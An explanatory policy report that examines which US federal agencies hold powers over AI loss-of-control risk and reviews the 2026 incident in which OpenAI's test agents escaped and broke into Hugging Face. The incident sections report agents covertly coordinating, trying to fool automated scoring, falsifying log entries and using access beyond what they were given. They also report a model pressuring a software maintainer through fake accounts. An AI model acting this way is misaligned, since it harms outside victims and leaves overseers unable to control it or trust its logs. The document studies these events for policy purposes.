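# Which US federal agency is responsible for AI loss-of-control risk?

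## What is loss-of-control risk, and what would make an agency responsible for it?

Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will act outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and that they will not be able to easily correct or stop it. Several US federal agencies work on parts of the problem, mostly by testing AI models, writing guidance or defending computer networks, but no act of Congress makes any one of them responsible for all of it. Proposals to change this would give responsibility to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department or a new agency. Comparing these proposals requires a clear definition of the risk and of what "responsible" means in American administrative law.

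### The risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance by running scams or breaking into computers. Malfunctions are failures of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of AI through society. Loss of control is in the malfunctions group, along with ordinary unreliability.

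Loss of control differs from misuse in the source of the harmful act. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank's computers and it does, the model has followed its user's wishes, and the police have a person to look for. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision) breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch, there may be no such person. The two can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues allow for that case but treat misalignment as the more common worry.

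Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals or behavior of an AI system and what its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. The agent was misaligned, but the researchers never lost control of it, because they could switch it off at any time.

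In a hypothetical case of loss of control, a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud computing account to tidy up old files. The agent opens new accounts, moves its work there and keeps running after the company revokes its access. The staff can see that something is wrong but cannot readily stop the agent.

Self-replication is a narrower risk, in which an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control. The copy must include the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. The study demonstrated only the copying step. To survive outside the laboratory, a copy would also need computing power and a way to pay for it or steal it.

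Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. A misaligned system may remain safely contained in a laboratory. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argue that malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control. The AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it with the access and permissions to do damage. All three can be met during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. An agency that sees only products on the market would therefore learn of the danger late.

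Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They made that judgment before the incidents of the following summer. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill, unveiled in July, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

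The legal definition of loss of control determines when an agency's responsibility begins. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agency with that definition in its statute might have no duty to act until action was nearly useless. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses a much broader definition. As quoted by Stix and colleagues, it covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, includes a customer-service chatbot that writes a poem.

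Stix and colleagues propose grading events instead. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Bounded events are the natural focus of an agency's work, but the agency would also need reports of deviations, since they may be the only warning it gets.

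The phrase "loss of control" already appears in federal documents with other meanings, so its use in an existing rule does not by itself give an agency authority over AI. Stix and colleagues found the phrase used in aviation for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path, in road safety for a car that leaves the driver's intended course, and in cybersecurity for unauthorized access to personal data.

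### How an agency gets its powers

A federal agency can regulate only within the limits of its enabling statute, the act of Congress that gives it its mission and powers. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the main powers that such statutes grant.

Rulemaking is the power to issue regulations that bind private companies. Usually the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, responds to them and then issues a final version. Investigation includes subpoenas, audits and demands for documents. This power matters a great deal for AI because companies keep most of the details of how they train and test models as trade secrets. Without it, the government depends on what companies volunteer and on whistleblowers, who may lose their careers. Adjudication means applying the rules to a particular case. Enforcement ranges from warnings and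 fines to lawsuits in federal court.

Some agencies that know a lot about technology have few of these powers. Sharma and Rozenshtein give two examples: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. Both work mainly through standards and advice that companies may adopt or ignore. (For CISA this is slightly too strong, since a 2022 law directed it to write a binding rule on reporting cyber incidents.)

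An agency also needs funding. The Constitution bars spending that Congress has not appropriated, so an agency can have a good statute but no staff to carry it out. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that many agencies are chronically underfunded, and that those with funds still struggle to match the salaries AI companies offer.

### What an executive order can do

A president can direct agencies to use the powers they already have. An order can set priorities, move staff, make agencies share information and put one official in charge of a joint effort. It cannot authorize an agency to issue subpoenas or fine companies if Congress has not given the agency those powers.

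The standard precedent on a president's power to issue orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful because the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Truman's order had no basis in either. Executive orders still open by citing these sources of authority. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of September 29, invokes authority vested in the president "by the Constitution and the laws" of the United States.

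The Trump administration's work on AI this year shows the limit. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the June 2 order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). A successor can dissolve such a body as quickly as a president can set it up.

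### Why an old statute is hard to stretch

If Congress has not acted, an agency might look for authority in a law that predates modern AI. Two lines of Supreme Court decisions have made this riskier.

For forty years, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In that case, a federal agency had required herring boat owners to pay for onboard observers, though the statute did not clearly let it do so. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from the agency's view, but they may not accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

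Under the major questions doctrine, an agency making a decision of "vast economic and political significance" must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. The agency had based the plan on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act.

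Suppose an agency relied on a phrase about unsafe products in a decades-old statute to halt the training of a frontier model. The developer could sue, arguing that power over the direction of a whole industry is a major question that Congress never addressed. If the court disagreed, the developer could still argue that the agency had misread the statute, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading. The agency might win, but the case could take years, and a judge might suspend the order in the meantime, even though the risk could unfold in days. It is less clear how strictly courts would apply the major questions doctrine when a president invokes national security.

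Neither doctrine stops Congress from deliberately giving an agency this power. *Loper Bright* expressly allows statutes to delegate discretion to an agency, within constitutional limits. A new law that named loss-of-control risk and authorized an agency to issue stop orders would remove most of the difficulty.

### Seven parts of responsibility

An agency can be responsible for loss of control in a weak sense if its staff study the subject. The stronger sense, which is what matters in an emergency, has seven parts, and readers can check each one against the text of a law or a budget.

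| Part | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | A statute names loss of control of AI, or plainly describes it, as the agency's job | A broad mission, such as security, that officials could read to include it |
| Jurisdiction over developers | Powers that reach the private companies building frontier models, including internal deployment | Authority over the government's own AI, or only over released products |
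| Right to information | Developers must provide records, test results and access on demand | Sharing by agreement |
| Power to set standards | Binding rules on matters such as testing, containment and monitoring | Voluntary guidelines |
| Power to order a stop | A shutdown order: a legally binding government order to stop, suspend or slow an AI system | A request to delay a release |
| Duty to respond to incidents | The agency must act when a system escapes control | Permission to help if a company asks |
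| Staff and money | Funds from Congress for this work, and people able to do it | Borrowed staff and money from other programs |

The same list can be used to assess bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, so it does well on jurisdiction and information. The FRONTIER Act lacks binding federal safety standards, which are also on the list.

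The list of seven parts helps identify any part that no agency holds, or that an agency holds only because a president directed it to. An agency that held all seven would not necessarily be the right choice, and the parts may be split on purpose. In aviation, one agency regulates airlines and another investigates crashes, partly so that the investigators can criticize the regulator.

As of early December 2026, several federal agencies hold some of these parts, but no statute gives any of them all seven for AI loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI by June 2025. Federal efforts relied on existing powers and voluntary commitments. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe were all still proposals on December 4, 2026.

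The Commerce Department's use of export controls is the hardest case for this claim. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing regime built without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support its point that the government can already keep a model off the market.

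That power is substantial, but it covers only part of the list. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They do not by themselves stop a developer from running a model on its own computers for its own American staff, where a loss of control could begin. The power to restrict exports also does not require any official to respond when an AI system escapes human control.

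## What happened when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

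Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than the GPT-5.6 models it sells. The other was a more capable research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the research model.

### The break-in

The agents reached the public internet on July 8 and were active inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. They ran code on 41 of its servers, collected passwords and keys for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

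According to OpenAI, the agents also entered four accounts on four outside services. They took over software that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running, although Modal reported that its own platform was not compromised.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement said the agents were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, often because their assigned tasks were impossible.

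The researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found small falsified entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated, so a government investigator could not rely on such logs without checking them.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had warnings before July 8. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unapproved messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to a cyber test, but the responders on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

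OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response. The agents may also have targeted Hugging Face before July. According to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), independent investigators found that the agents had compromised two user accounts there. OpenAI's timeline includes the use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but the company found no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

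| Date in July 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| By July 16 | Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion. It published a notice without knowing whose AI was responsible, and told law enforcement. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI exposed agents moving through its research network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
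| July 21 | OpenAI told the public. |
| By July 23 | The White House science adviser had received a briefing. |

The dates in the table come from the companies, except the last, which comes from a White House official. One date is in dispute. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognized its own agent after reading Hugging Face's notice of July 16, four days earlier than OpenAI says it did. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. An agency with the right to demand internal records could settle the question.

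### Other incidents

By early August, Anthropic had also confirmed a hacking incident, according to Al Jazeera's *White House to meet AI firms on advanced model safety*.

Another incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites the incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute as evidence that AI companies already struggle to monitor and control new models.

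Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model misused access it already had and did not need to escape. A more secure test environment would have prevented OpenAI's incident but not this one, unless the institute had also cut off the internet.

The unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's model in the institute's tests were less serious. OpenAI reported two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both as it looked for a way into a simulated network. In one, it used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and it also registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it opened part of its test environment to the public internet as part of an attempt that failed.

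### Was this loss of control?

In the OpenAI case, the agents clearly acted outside the direction of the people responsible for them, but it is less clear whether those people could readily have stopped them. The alert on July 19 came shortly after noon GMT, and staff began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop an agent by ending its run. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by July 12, partly because many runs had finished. For most of the incident, OpenAI failed to stop the agents because it had not understood what they were doing.

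Neither company reported that any agent copied itself or kept running after OpenAI shut it down. But on July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the internal software service.

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, this incident looks like a deviation, because it caused real harm but came nowhere near the economic threshold for a national-level event. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and pointed out that its commercial products have protections that these tests lacked. In a later experiment, its usual ChatGPT instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about internal testing, where developers remove protections on purpose. OpenAI was also not running its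 monitoring system in internal testing, and it estimates that the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

### Which agencies knew?

Hugging Face reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies" that it did not name. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, also reported that the FBI declined to comment, so it is not publicly known whether the bureau opened a case. Hugging Face's complaint was about an unknown attacker. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had not acted with malicious intent. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

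Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). His office advises the president and has no power to regulate companies. It is not public who briefed him or whether the briefing came before OpenAI's announcement.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI notified CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, or CISA, the cybersecurity agency in Homeland Security, during the emergency, though it may have done so privately. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the outside researchers and the affected companies, but no government agency. Two months earlier, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had reported that CISA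 was taking a back seat in the government's response to AI hacking threats, and that companies were unsure whom to contact there after deep staff cuts.

### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

No federal law required a developer to report that its AI had escaped a test. Congress had not defined an AI incident, set rules for reporting one or decided who should investigate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). The 2022 law on cyber-incident reporting requires reports from critical-infrastructure companies that suffer an incident, not from the developer of the AI that causes one.

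The two main state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, make developers publish safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models. IFP found that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this incident. Part of the reason is that California's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

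OpenAI therefore chose to go public, but it did so under pressure, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and its investigators had found traces leading to OpenAI. A developer would face less pressure if no victim had gone public. OpenAI made no public announcement in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission, or on July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over the internal software service.

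### Who investigated?

The companies did most of the investigating. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so the staff switched to an openly available model on their own computers. OpenAI ran its own inquiry with CrowdStrike.

The clearest compulsory demand for information came from Alabama, whose attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Alabama had earlier joined other states in a letter demanding transparency. OpenAI responded that it would give its technical report to the relevant government authorities (Deccan Chronicle, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After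 Hugging Face Breach*). US Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, September 10, 2026). No federal agency has publicly announced an investigation.

The administration concentrated on future models. On August 4, officials met AI companies to discuss the voluntary testing that Trump's June order had called for. Axios reported that the officials presented a framework with no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, and did not let the companies photograph it. Sources also told Axios it was unclear which models the framework covered.

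Even if well run, that scheme would probably have missed the main model behind the attack, because the June order concerns models due for release and OpenAI never planned to release its research model. Limits on a public launch also had no effect on use inside the company. Less than three weeks after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack from inside OpenAI.

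### Could anyone have ordered a halt?

No agency had a statute authorizing it to order OpenAI to stop the tests or shut down the models. That leaves open whether a president could have done so with emergency powers, but there is no public sign that anyone tried. The government does have leverage as a customer. The director of FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, warned that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed should not sell to the government, MeriTalk reported. That warning might change how a company behaves over months, but it would not stop an attack in progress. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two House members proposed a shutdown power, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

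Such a power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Until then, no official would have known to order a stop. The power might have helped earlier if OpenAI had been required to report the compromise its staff found on July 5. An agency could then have kept the tests shut down until it was satisfied with the repairs, whereas OpenAI restarted them two days later.

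A shutdown order could also have mattered afterwards. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, but it found another version still in use on July 29. It later paused some training of models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI made these decisions voluntarily, and some of the paused work was already resuming under conditions the company had set itself.

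## Does any federal agency already have this job?

No federal agency is fully responsible for AI loss-of-control risk. Some agencies have a mission related to loss of control but no power over AI developers, while others have strong powers over companies but for a different purpose. Congress has passed few laws about AI. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 AI bills enacted between 2017 and May 2025, out of hundreds introduced, and nearly half of the enacted bills were provisions in spending or defense laws. Agencies therefore work mostly from statutes that Congress wrote to address other dangers.

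### NIST's mission on AI

NIST's AI provision, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, comes closer to covering loss-of-control risk than most provisions do. It gives NIST a mission to "advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines, and associated methods" for AI. The director may support research and voluntary standards on the safety of AI systems, including their "control" and their ability to withstand unexpected inputs. A 2022 amendment added testbeds, which can be used to examine the conditions that lead an AI system to fail or malfunction. Under a plain reading of this language, NIST could study how agents escape from test environments.

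None of this can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. The director "may" do the work on safety and control but does not have to. Congress required NIST to develop a risk management framework, but made the framework voluntary and barred it from requiring any specific technology product. The section's only provision on information is for guidance on voluntary data sharing. The section gives CAISI, which is part of NIST, no power over developers.

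Congress authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. That section of the law gives no figure for later years. An authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money, so NIST could receive less. NIST therefore has part of the mission and part of the funding, but lacks the five parts of responsibility in between.

### Agencies that can compel companies

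The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a nearly complete set of regulatory powers, but its purpose is to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury associated with consumer products" (15 U.S.C. 2051), not against loss of control of AI. It can write mandatory safety standards and order recalls. A company that learns its product has a dangerous defect must tell the commission immediately, while OpenAI had no comparable duty in July.

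The commission's statute defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for consumers to buy or use, so a research model that a company never means to release does not fit. It is also doubtful that software on its own counts as an article. And the commission deals with death, physical injury and illness, none of which the Hugging Face break-in caused.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has much broader jurisdiction, which covers most companies. Under 15 U.S.C. 45, it must prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under 15 U.S.C. 46, it can order a company to answer written questions even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024, it used this power to order OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors to answer questions about their partnerships.

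The FTC can also make a company delete a model. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. If a company lied about its safety testing, the FTC could treat the lie as deception. If the company was honest and lost control of a model anyway, the FTC would have to show unfairness. Under its statute, that means a practice that causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has no stated mission on AI safety and no duty to respond when a system escapes.

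The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law's policy section, 50 U.S.C. 4811, sets the goal of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". BIS can require licenses, subpoena records and punish violators, and in June it used the law to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

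The export control powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depend on a transfer to a foreign country or a foreign person. If an AI system copied its weights to a server abroad, that might count as an export, but licensing relies on a person applying before the transfer, which would not happen if the system escaped on its own. BIS could investigate the developer afterwards, but it has no statutory duty to find or contain the copy.

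### Police, intelligence and nuclear agencies

The FBI's authority begins with 28 U.S.C. 533, which lets the attorney general appoint officials "to detect and prosecute crimes against the United States". With a warrant or a grand jury subpoena, FBI agents can get records from any AI company and seize its computers. But they must first suspect a crime, and most crimes require a person with a guilty state of mind. The bureau also chooses which cases to pursue, and it cannot tell developers how to contain their models.

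One mission of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, is to "reduce global danger from weapons of mass destruction" (50 U.S.C. 2401). Testing whether a model can help someone design a bomb fits that mission well, but stopping a model from copying itself does not. Under 15 U.S.C. 9461, the Energy Department must also run an AI research program, which includes making AI methods more reliable for the department's own purposes. The department thus has scientists and money for related research, but no authority over AI developers outside the nuclear field.

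The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and protects classified networks. Congress has also established its AI Security Center in statute, and the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act tasks the center with writing guidance to protect advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. Some of that guidance could help with loss of control, since a barrier that keeps a spy from copying a model's weights may also keep the model from copying its own weights. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses outside attackers. The president's June order also gave the NSA a role in the voluntary testing of new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

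6 U.S.C. 652 requires CISA's director to "lead cybersecurity and critical infrastructure security programs". The agency can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and can help a private company respond to a cyber incident if the company asks. Since 2021, it has also had a narrow subpoena power to identify the owner of a vulnerable system connected to critical infrastructure. That could help CISA warn a victim of an escaped AI agent, but it would not let CISA inspect the laboratory the agent came from.

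### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Homeland Security as a whole has a broader mission than CISA. The department's founding statute, 6 U.S.C. 111, directs it to act as "a focal point regarding natural and manmade crises and emergency planning". In December 2022, Congress gave the department a further duty that plainly covers loss of control, but that duty is to assess the risk.

The duty comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as part of a defense authorization act. The U.S. Code version lists examples of catastrophic and existential threats, including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and ends with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The words "accidental" and "development" cover an AI system that escapes from a company's laboratory without anyone intending it.

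The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these threats. They must work with many other officials, including the FBI director, the Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST. The U.S. Code requires the resulting report to Congress to estimate the risk over the next 30 years and list even very unlikely threats. The report must also recommend legislation where appropriate and explain what limits the department's ability to assess the risk.

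RAND (2024) carried out the first assessment through a research center it runs for Homeland Security. The Act does not mention AI by name, but a summary by AEI, a Washington think tank, lists AI as one of the six risks in the assessment. The department has therefore already overseen a study of catastrophic risk from AI, though the study did not require anything of AI companies. It appeared almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Act calls for a report only every ten years, so the next is not due until December 2033.

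Under a rule of construction in the U.S. Code, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. If an assessment showed that a company was about to lose control of a dangerous model, the Secretary could warn Congress and other agencies, but the Act would not let the Secretary demand the company's records or stop its tests.

The Act also requires a relief plan for catastrophes. The plan must provide for the basic needs of civilians, on the assumption that several kinds of critical infrastructure are down and that the military may be too busy to help. FEMA must then lead an exercise to test the plan. The plan could save many lives after an AI disaster, but it would not help stop the system that caused it.

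An earlier draft, which the House Rules Committee (2022) posted in July of that year, would have directed the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. The enacted version has no such committee. The committee would not have been a regulator, but it would have given officials a regular place to discuss these risks between reports.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

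Congress came close to addressing loss-of-control risk again in December 2025, when it required the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee covers AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most jobs that now require human thinking. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the committee to develop a strategy for governing such systems that considers "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". This is about as direct a reference to loss of control as Congress has made in law.

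The committee's duties concern the Defense Department's own use of AI and the AI programs of US adversaries. It has no authority over a private company's internal tests. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it expires at the end of 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. They found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that it had been set up or had met, though the law does not require the department to announce either. The committee could still be useful, because its co-chairs are the department's second-ranking civilian and the second-ranking officer of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the co-chairs take an interest, the Pentagon will plan for risks it might otherwise neglect. They may instead hand the work to junior staff and produce a report that satisfies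 Congress but changes little.

The same act created a separate team to assess the AI models that the department uses. The team's framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Only systems with at least 500 users in the department each year count as major, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this definition could leave out some of the most powerful systems. A similar rule at OpenAI would have excluded the research model behind most of the July attack.

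The Pentagon has some influence over private developers through its contracts. Another section of the act directs the department to write security requirements for contractors that develop or host AI, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering. But a developer could avoid these requirements by not selling to the Pentagon, and the department has so far put speed first. In a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

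The Defense Department has an office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI, but the office is understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The agencies compared

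In the table below, "partly" means an agency has a limited form of the power, or has it for another purpose that could cover some cases of loss of control. No agency gets a "yes" for any part.

| Agency | Stated mission | Jurisdiction over developers | Right to information | Power to set standards | Power to order a stop | Duty to respond | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
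| BIS | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| FTC | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| CPSC | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| FBI | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Energy and NNSA | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Defense and NSA | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Homeland Security and FEMA | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
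| CISA | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |

None of the agencies with part of the AI safety mission can order a developer to stop. Other agencies could stop one in some cases, but they have no mission on AI safety. Coverage is weakest in the column on the duty to respond, where Homeland Security is rated "partly" only because it must plan for the aftermath of catastrophes in general.

### Could agencies do the job with the powers they have?

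The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of new AI regulation often think existing law is enough if agencies use it fully, and cites Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation as an example. They argue that current laws can reduce the risks, while new rules written too soon would hold back American companies. Lawfare placed the Trump administration in a camp that favored limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law was not enough.

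Supporters of tougher enforcement have argued that agencies can apply existing law to AI. In 2023, then FTC chair Lina Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the ..." The next year, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a joint report by the Center for American Progress and the policy group Governing for Impact, made more than 80 recommendations for how the White House and the agencies for labor, education, housing and finance could use their existing authority.

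That approach works best when AI is a new way of doing something the law already covers. If a bank's AI system discriminates against loan applicants, the bank's regulator can act because lending discrimination was already illegal. No regulator has comparable authority over loss of control inside an AI laboratory. The 2024 report did not analyze how likely its recommendations were to survive in court, and it concluded that new AI legislation would still be necessary.

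Agencies have also been slow to find out what powers they have. In 2020, the White House budget office told them to identify any statutes that let them regulate AI. The report found that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have answered in detail.

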